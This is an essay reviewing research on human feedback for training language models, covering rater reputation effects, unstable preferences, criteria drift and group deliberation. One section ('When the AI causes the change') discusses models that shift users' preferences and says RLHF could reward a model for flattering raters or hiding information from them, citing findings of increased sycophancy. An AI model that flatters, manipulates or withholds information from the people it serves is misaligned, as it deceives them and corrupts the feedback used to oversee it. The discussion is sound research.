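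Making ratings more public has a diminishing effect. If some people care more about their image than others, greater visibility makes observers suspect that good deeds are for show, so they give less credit for them. In one version of the model, once acts are very visible, making them eight times as visible only doubles the reputational incentive.

### Surveys, public opinion and voting

Survey researchers have long worried about social desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes it as a tendency to give the socially preferred response rather than the most accurate one. Bénabou and Tirole cite an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson. When asked what mattered to them in a car, people ranked environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom, but they roughly reversed the order for their neighbours. They may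 have misjudged their neighbours, but car dealers' answers fell in between, which suggests that people were also flattering themselves.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people may make an effort even when nobody is watching because they also care about their image in their own eyes. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge what kind of person they are partly from their past actions. If so, making ratings anonymous would reduce the influence of reputation but not eliminate it.

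In a passage from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, the economist Timur Kuran defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. As The Hindu explains, people's willingness to speak depends on how popular they think their opinion is. Someone who opposes a lockdown may keep quiet because they believe most people support it, and their silence then makes support look even stronger. Psychologists have described similar situations on college campuses, where students seemed to accept binge drinking although most privately disapproved.

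The political theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky offered a different reason people might express something other than what they want to happen. Voters in a large election have almost no chance of deciding the result, so they risk almost nothing by voting for a policy they would hate to live under. Hudelson (1987), in *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting*, quotes their view that voting, like speech, provides "an outlet for one's moral sentiments".

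The same arithmetic applies to a thumbs-down. Suppose a chatbot's crude jokes are worth $10 a year to a user, whose rating has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending them. The expected cost of a thumbs-down is then a hundredth of a cent, so even slight satisfaction from condemning the joke would outweigh it. Expressive choice doesn't require an audience. Brennan and Lomasky even thought that secrecy might encourage malicious votes more than generous ones, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019).

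The experimental evidence for this theory is mixed. Tyran and Wagner (2016) reviewed nine papers and found that two supported it, three supported it weakly and four did not support it. An experiment on AI training also found the opposite of what a simple version of the theory would predict. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used the same kind of dictator game as in their study of future players, but varied each dictator's share of the algorithm's training data. Where the two players' interests conflicted, dictators chose selfishly 66% of the time if the algorithm learned only from them, and 80% of the time if they supplied 1% of its data.

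If people express their ideals more freely when it costs them less, the second group should have been more generous. The researchers think that having little influence gave people an excuse to be selfish. In support of this, dictators who alone trained an algorithm that would decide for *other* people were about as generous as those training one for themselves. However, the experiment doesn't cleanly test expressive choice, because being generous while training the algorithm still cost the dictators real money, unlike giving a thumbs-down.

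### Raters who depend on a client's approval

For paid raters, the audience also controls their income. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) describes a system in which clients can reject work and withhold payment but keep the data, and in which workers often assume the client knows better. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers in the Global South who suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid.

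Workers may also come to share the client's view. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, found that workers came to treat the categories imposed on them as natural. Such workers aren't hiding a private opinion, so promising them anonymity might not change their feedback. Anonymity may matter more to other workers. In interviews for *Label from Somewhere* (2026), some annotators said it protected them and let them engage more deeply with a task that asked for personal information.

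Some of the checks that clients run on raters' work reward guessing what other raters will choose. Suppose a rater prefers answer B, expects 70% of the other raters to choose A, and will earn a 5-cent bonus for agreeing with a randomly chosen one of them. Choosing A earns an average of 3.5 cents and choosing B earns 1.5, so honesty costs the rater 2 cents. Coyne points out that Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, did not filter raters for agreement in their 2022 work on RLHF, partly because they hoped to benefit from a variety of views.

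Another method is to hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying a bonus to raters who do well on the test questions, and choosing as test questions those on which an existing reward model is most confident. In a trial with 90 raters, these questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than questions with an instruction to pick a particular option. But the theory behind the bonus assumes that raters differ only in how much effort they make. In one version, effort takes the place of β in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater who works hard at guessing what the client wants would probably pass the test.

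Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing raters' preferences with an expert's is a poor check because raters have different preferences. They propose checking instead whether each rater is self-consistent. This removes the reward for following the majority, but a rater who always tries to please the client can still be perfectly consistent.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that an audience changes paid annotation. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide which 30% of them were offered the job again at double the pay. In the control group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy. In another group, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's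 answer.

Workers in the control group switched answers in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers whose evaluator could see them switch. The two groups' initial answers were equally accurate, but final answers were 79.1% accurate in the control group and 76.4% accurate in the observed group. The observed workers seem to have rejected good advice because they didn't want to look as though they lacked confidence in their own judgment, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only their future accuracy. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good track records did not help.

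Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers evaluate each other and gave them a financial incentive to pick accurate partners. The workers penalised each other slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one mistake.

This shows that reputation can change labels even when the client wants accuracy. But the images had correct answers, and workers were hiding their reliance on AI, not their opinion of an output. None of these studies randomly varied who would see a rater's preferences between chatbot answers, or compared anonymous raters with named ones. So there is very little direct evidence that an audience distorts RLHF data, and not enough to estimate how large the effect is. A good experiment would randomly tell raters that their names would be seen by nobody, by other raters, or by the client, and then have them all rate the same answers.

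If who is watching affects raters' judgments, collecting more ratings may not remove the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about stressful working conditions, which could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Raters who all want to impress one client could be biased in the same way.

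### Exaggerating to change the model

A rater may also misreport an opinion to influence the system, without caring what anyone thinks of them. Suppose five people score how formal an assistant should be from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four say 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the fifth wants 7. If the fifth answers honestly, the average is 5, but answering 10 raises it to 5.6, which is closer to what they want. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 5 either way.

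*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this problem. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

The evidence that people adapt feedback to influence an algorithm is stronger than the evidence that they do it to impress others. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a music player. Those who learned that its algorithm was based mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who learned that it was based mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personalised recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting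 too many similar recommendations.

Someone who ignores a song they like in order to communicate with an algorithm produces the same data as someone who dislikes it. They would likely stop ignoring the song if they learned that the algorithm no longer collected data, even if friends could still see what they played. Someone who avoids the song out of embarrassment would likely play it only once friends could no longer see. People training an AI to play the ultimatum game did not clearly fit either pattern. They stayed strict when there was no webcam icon to remind them of an observer, and also after the training had ended.

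### Is signalling noise or evidence of a norm?

If a developer wants to know how much raters dislike the joke, the extra reports caused by an audience are an error to remove. But if the chatbot will tell jokes at office parties, the developer may also want to know which jokes people would be embarrassed to let pass. The rise from 40% to 60% in the example is some evidence of this, because raters who report the joke to look principled must believe their audience disapproves of it.

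Raters who answer to please an audience may be wrong about the norms others hold, as the students who drank to fit in were wrong about each other. If that audience is the client, the developer learns only what raters think the developer wants. Such feedback is therefore evidence of the norm a rater *believes* others hold, and much weaker evidence that anyone holds it.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the same raters can all report the joke or all stay silent, whatever they think of it. Suppose most raters object strongly, with the number at each level of v rising in proportion to v, so that the average v is ⅔. Reputation matters a great deal (m = 6), and the cost of reporting is 3.5. If everyone else reports the joke, anyone who stays silent looks like the rare person with v = 0. Avoiding that impression is worth 6 × ⅔ = 4, so even a rater who doesn't mind the joke at all will report it. If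 nobody else reports it, a lone reporter looks only somewhat more principled than average, which is worth 6 × ⅓ = 2. Even a rater with the strongest possible objection (v = 1) then gains only 1 + 2 = 3 by reporting, less than the cost, and so stays silent.

The same raters, with the same opinions, could therefore all report the joke or all stay silent. To learn their opinions, a developer could ask them privately what they think of the joke and, separately, what they expect other raters to say. In the survey about cars, those two kinds of question produced nearly opposite rankings.

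## How often do raters change their minds, and what does a change mean?

Even a rater who chooses privately and honestly may choose differently next week. Suppose a user sends a chatbot a photo of a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. Answer A explains that nobody can tell from a photo. Answer B says it is a field mushroom and suggests frying it in butter. A rater compares these answers once a week for four weeks, and picks B the first time and A the other three times.

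Perhaps the rater liked B at first because it answered the question, then read that deadly mushrooms can look like edible ones. If so, they changed their mind once and will keep picking A. A second rater, who picks A, A, B, A, may simply be wavering. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a fixed reward function treats the two raters identically. It fits best when the probability of choosing A is three quarters, which puts A's reward above B's by

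ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The order of the answers makes no difference, because the model multiplies the probabilities of the four choices. It then predicts that each rater has a one in four chance of picking B next time. That is about right for the second rater and much too high for the first. Adjusting β doesn't help, because these choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward.

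At least five causes could produce three As and a B.

| Cause | How it could produce three As and a B | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater prefers A but clicks at random half the time | Mistakes on questions with obvious answers |
| No opinion | The rater in effect tosses a coin, which gives exactly three As one time in four | The rater chooses "can't judge" when it is offered |
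| A preference built on the spot | The rater picks A when thinking about safety and B when thinking about directness | The choice varies with the wording or order of the question |
| Learning the task | The rater judged tone until they reread the guidelines | The rater's answers to similar questions change at the same time |
| Being moved by a reason | The rater learned about poisonous lookalikes | The rater can give the reason, and switches back if it no longer applies |

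The last cause can look like the third, since both raters respond to a real consideration. The difference is that the rater who learned about lookalikes would still pick A when considering both safety and directness.

A developer should handle these cases differently, for example by discarding the careless answers but keeping the latest answer from someone who has learned something.

### How often raters agree with themselves

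The usual way to measure a rater's consistency is to give them some of the same items again later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that this is expensive and that the extra work can make raters tired, distracted or careless, so the test may cause some of the inconsistency it measures. Another way is to check whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But Maurice, whose preferences among Rome, home and the mountains were circular, would fail that check even though he could explain each choice.

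Few datasets used for RLHF contain repeated items. One exception is the data for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one of the answers drew on stored information about them. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 73.9% where they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

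The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. That is understandable, but with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Some of the 24 disagreements may also not have been reversals, because a rater who answered "about the same" the second time counted as disagreeing.

Leaving those ties aside, at least three quite different explanations would produce 68% agreement:

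1. Raters have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. They then agree with themselves with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
2. Raters have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and toss a coin in the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68.
3. Raters never waver, but they changed their minds for good about 32% of the pairs.

A third session would help distinguish the third explanation from the first two. Among pairs where a rater had switched, the third answer should match the second only half the time under the first two explanations, but nearly always under the third explanation.

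People can be steadier than this on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Staying within one point is a lenient standard, and judging similarity is different from stating a preference. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other about overall similarity, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each may have had a stable but different idea of what "similar" meant.

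Over longer periods, people's circumstances change too. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these ratings might have moved even without the event.

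Li and colleagues then tested 25 AI models on simulated users whose preferences had changed. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, and then wanted direct advice. The conversations mentioned the event but not the new preference, and all the models tended to give answers that suited the old preference. Adding a sentence that stated the change made two of the newest models in the test 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate.

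### Ratings with no preference behind them

A rater who gives inconsistent answers may never have had a preference to change. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people also have constructed preferences, which they build from whatever considerations come to mind when someone asks.

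Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both are common in RLHF data. They looked at PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated AI answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, someone rated the same answer from the same model twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted these cases into four categories.

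| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
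| Genuine preference, still unsettled | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

These percentages cover only ratings that changed, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart. But the two answers were virtually identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers.

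The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They see this link between content and category as support for the taxonomy, but they had used the content to assign the categories.

Another possible explanation for the "Hello" scores is that PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side. Someone might score a greeting 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to three better ones without changing their opinion of it.

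Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

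The averages suggest that the score differences had different causes in two of the pairs. For a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). Differences like these cancel out over many raters. For the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would not remove that gap. It may be an effect of wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. But the second request referred to maximising the reactor's power output, which some raters may have considered a more innocent aim.

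Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. However, they measured inconsistency across different prompts on the same theme, rather than by having people rate the same prompt twice. They compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. Someone who thinks that some requests about animal cruelty are much worse than others may therefore count as less consistent than someone who gives them all 95.

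The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. In simulated panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11, and drawing from a random half would probably change some too. So the result is good evidence that harm labels depend on who the raters are, but weak evidence that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

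### Does a real preference have to be stable?

Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, to predict what people do, and to fit with their related attitudes. They accept that stability alone doesn't show that a preference is genuine, since someone can consistently misunderstand a question, and that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they think a genuine preference should normally be stable over time.

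The rater who learned about poisonous mushrooms fails this test. They picked B and then A for the same question, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat low consistency over time as the sign of a non-attitude. This would hold even though the question is factual and one answer is clearly dangerous. The researchers classified seven of their eight factual cases as non-attitudes, because they saw no good reason to change a score when an answer's quality was clear. In one of these, a rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether people may bury a geocache. The rater may have been careless, but they could also have looked up the rules in between and misread them, which would have given them a reason for the change, though a mistaken one.

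Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that they expect the same answer only under equivalent conditions, which no longer hold once a rater has learned something. That is fair, but a dataset of scores doesn't record what the rater learned. The test therefore needs an extra question, such as "You chose B last time. What changed?" Raters can invent explanations, so a developer should also check whether the rater applies the new reason to similar questions.

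Changing the interval between the two ratings doesn't solve the problem. Raters may remember and repeat their first answer after a short interval, while a longer one gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons. For an easy check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, but those items may teach the rater what to look for.

### Working out a standard by grading

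In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw this happen with nine developers who were building automatic checks for a language model. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each one. A tool suggested criteria and asked the developers to give sample outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

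Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, though they had to start a new round in the tool to do so. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which *most* items were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said.

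Several developers went back and changed their earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. A test of stability would rate that developer as consistent, even though the grades hid a change of mind.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, and compare graders to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more essays. This is a guess, since their sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, but raised the question of how much of this was real drift and how much a reaction to the particular outputs. Some of its participants' earlier themes became less common, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Designers of evaluation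 tools have accepted the basic idea, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool built on the principle that criteria should come from looking at outputs.

It is hard to say whether the developers who relaxed "all" to "most" improved their standard. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their expectations because the model kept breaking it.

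### When the AI causes the change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. Their model adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ.

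In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, what the system should do depends on whether it uses Bob's scores from before or after he changed.

- **Bob at each moment.** Over three steps, showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time work roughly like this.
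- **Bob at the start.** The system leaves him alone. But if he already believed the theories when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to win him back if he began to have doubts.
- **Bob at the end.** The system converts him even if it can act only once, because he gives his score after the conversion.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF most resembles the last of these, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Training could then reward a model for flattering raters or hiding information from them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found some of this behaviour in *PRISM-X*, where models they trained on PRISM ratings became more sycophantic and more eager to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations. This doesn't show that the models changed anyone's preferences, because people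 may already have liked flattery.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that holds people to their past preferences will suit them less and less as their circumstances change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious one permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

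That seems right for conspiracy theories. But suppose the system is offering Bob swimming lessons, which he dreads now but would love once he could swim. Many people would want the system to encourage him, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy. This would help against a system that radicalises people quickly. But it could also block a warning about poisonous mushrooms, which can reverse a preference in seconds, and allow flattery that stays under the limit for years. The limit must therefore also depend on how the system caused the change, including whether it gave the person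 a good reason.

The rater who read about mushrooms could defend the change to their earlier self, because both want to keep the user from being poisoned. Bob may also have kept some aims through his conversion, such as wanting to know the truth, and he could use them to judge whether the conspiracy theories deserved his belief. The model leaves those aims out because it represents Bob, before and after, only by how much reward he would assign to each thing the system might do.

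## Do discussion and giving reasons improve people's judgments?

The rater who read about poisonous mushrooms changed their mind without discussing it with anyone. A developer could also let raters argue with each other, or at least read each other's reasons, and then choose again. This costs much more than collecting clicks, so to justify the expense it would have to improve raters' judgments, not just make them agree more. The improvement is easiest to test on questions with known answers.

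### Arguing about questions with right answers

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were not always obvious, since working in a city did not count as living there, but holding national office did count as living in the country. Workers answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then switch answers.

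The 51 workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and the 116 who went through every step were right 71% of the time. But the second group's first answers were already 66% right, so more than half of the difference was there before they read anyone else's argument. Having to justify an answer may have made people more careful, though the researchers could not rule out that different kinds of workers had joined the two groups.

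In another experiment, workers switched answers 20% of the time after reading a fellow worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. A switch was about as likely to lead to the right answer in one case as in the other. So the researchers' arguments persuaded workers more often but didn't make them better at judging when to switch. In an early prototype, bad arguments had led almost as many workers away from the right answer as good arguments led towards it. Drapeau and colleagues got better results from workers who wrote complex justifications, whose accuracy rose from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered.

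The full system reached 84% on these sentences, compared with 58% for a majority vote at the same cost. Adding voters did not help, because most people got the hardest sentences wrong.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had pairs of workers who disagreed discuss their answers in a live chat instead of reading a stored argument. On similar sentences, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read a stored argument. On a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, it rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, but only 12 people did the puzzle, and they earned a bonus for ending with the right answer.

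Chen and colleagues read the chats to find out why workers switched answers. They attributed 79% of the switches on sentences, and 55% of those on puzzles, to a convincing argument. In the rest, workers had learned the rules or agreed on what something meant. Workers who had argued did slightly better on new questions they answered alone, but the difference was not significant. So although discussion clearly corrected answers, it may not have improved workers' own judgment.

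These workers might have improved only because they looked at a question twice, or because learning that somebody disagreed made them think harder. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this with the same kind of sentences in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Some people reconsidered alone, some saw who disagreed with them, and some discussed the question in small groups. Only discussion raised accuracy. The first two conditions had just 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement in them, but the result suggests that hearing the arguments mattered.

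Schaekermann and colleagues also had groups discuss whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, which is often a matter of interpretation. Participants could declare a disagreement irresolvable. When everyone in a group said they disagreed because the case was subjective, the odds of the group reaching agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody said so (exp(−2.16) ≈ 0.12). But participants gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. After controlling for these explanations, groups were no less likely to resolve a disagreement about sarcasm than one about where somebody had lived.

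### Why agreement is not accuracy

Accuracy is a fair test for the sentences because official guidelines determine the correct answer, whatever two workers agree on. There are no such guidelines for whether people should stop eating beef, one of the questions OpenAI asked in its study of public preferences. Discussion might correct a rater's figure for the emissions from cattle, and a developer could check whether it did. But if the developer writes an answer key for how much weight a chatbot should give to beef's place in someone's culture, the test measures only how far raters come to share the developer's opinion.

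Higher agreement after discussion does not by itself show that people's judgments improved. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), annotators discussed which sentences in academic reviews were toxic, and their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.60 to 0.92. They may have understood toxicity better, or they may have settled on a shared convention, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers could dispute its definition. *DeliChess* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 65% to 92%, in how often trainee annotators' labels matched a set of reference labels. The trainees had seen the reference labels before revising their own, so the paper cautions against treating the 92% as independent agreement.

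Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right 70% of the time. All three agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), but the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If the second and third raters instead copy the first, all three always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time.

### The AI mediator

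Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied discussion of political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. An AI system, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, acted as a go-between:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, usually with reasons.
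2. A language model drafted statements for the whole group. A reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose among them by a simulated election.
3. Members ranked the chosen statements and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and members ranked those.

The mediator therefore still relied on predicted preferences, but these were about how to describe the group's opinions. People preferred its statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus.

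Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 (80 − 20), and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, the same as if one person had joined the majority in one group out of five. In one sample, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. It seemed to rise when groups preferred a human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

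Participants' accounts suggest a smaller effect on their opinions. They reported that their views moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and didn't move in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original statement did. Part of the benefit may have been better wording for opinions they already held.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because participants heard no expert evidence and the system did not check facts. Tessler and colleagues had trained it to write statements that people would endorse, rather than to help them judge well.

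### Later trials with language models

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 Americans' conversations with language models to earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss policy in small groups and question experts. The gap between the political parties narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations with models. The researchers use the polls as a standard for healthy influence. They explain in the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that this assumes people in the polls changed their minds mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. The assumption is plausible, but anyone who distrusts discussion will want evidence for it.

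A change of mind can have other causes. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot. The disagreeing chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents, so it can't have been moving them all towards the better view. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that opinions converged whether or not an AI had helped people reflect before their discussion. The paper treats a change of belief as neither good nor bad in itself, which seems wise.

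Projects that collect feedback for training language models have borrowed parts of this approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how Anthropic gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75, using Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements but do not reply to them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows the representative panel from citizens' assemblies, but not the discussion. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing public process for writing a model's principles. None of these papers compares a model trained on people's first answers with one trained on their answers after a discussion, so the case for deliberation in RLHF rests mostly on results from other tasks.

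### Conformity and confident speakers

People may give way in a discussion because they don't want to be the odd one out. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for this in groups that began split two against one. About half of these groups adopted the majority's answer, which the researchers took as evidence against groupthink. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided, so the lone dissenter may have persuaded the other two far less than half the time. Participants also used pseudonyms and could not see each other's final answers until everyone had submitted, so an open discussion among colleagues might go differently.

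In Tessler and colleagues' main experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to shrink majorities, because in a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. So something was drawing people towards the majority. It may have been social pressure, although people wrote their opinions and criticisms in private. It may also have been argument, since the side with more members usually supplies more reasons. People who saw a larger share of group statements favouring the majority were no more likely to move towards it, so repetition alone is a poor explanation.

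A group can also make a bad judgment when only one member knows an important fact and nobody asks about it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), group members received different information about several candidates, one of whom was the best choice. An AI that facilitated the whole group's discussion was better at bringing out the key facts about that candidate than one that helped members individually. A developer could use such a facilitator to draw out what a quiet rater knows, instead of steering everyone to a consensus.

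In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups in which one member wrote much more than another were more likely to agree and, on questions with a known answer, more likely to agree on the right one. This surprised the researchers. Perhaps the person who wrote most had found the rule that settled the question. Word count is also a poor measure of confidence. On a question of value, there may be no rule to find, and then nothing would show that a fluent speaker was wrong.

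### Reasons that people make up

Discussion would be less useful if the reasons people gave had little to do with their judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an example that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. People choosing between four identical pairs of stockings picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people often make moral judgments in a similar way, reacting quickly and reasoning afterwards.

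Looking for reasons can also make a judgment worse. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that students who analysed why they liked or disliked some strawberry jams before rating them agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. The students who analysed their reasons may have concentrated on whatever was easiest to put into words. The workers in Drapeau and colleagues' study seem to have benefited from writing justifications, perhaps because their task, unlike rating jam, came with written rules.

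Studies of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, raise doubts about the reasons people give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many confidently defended a choice they had not made.

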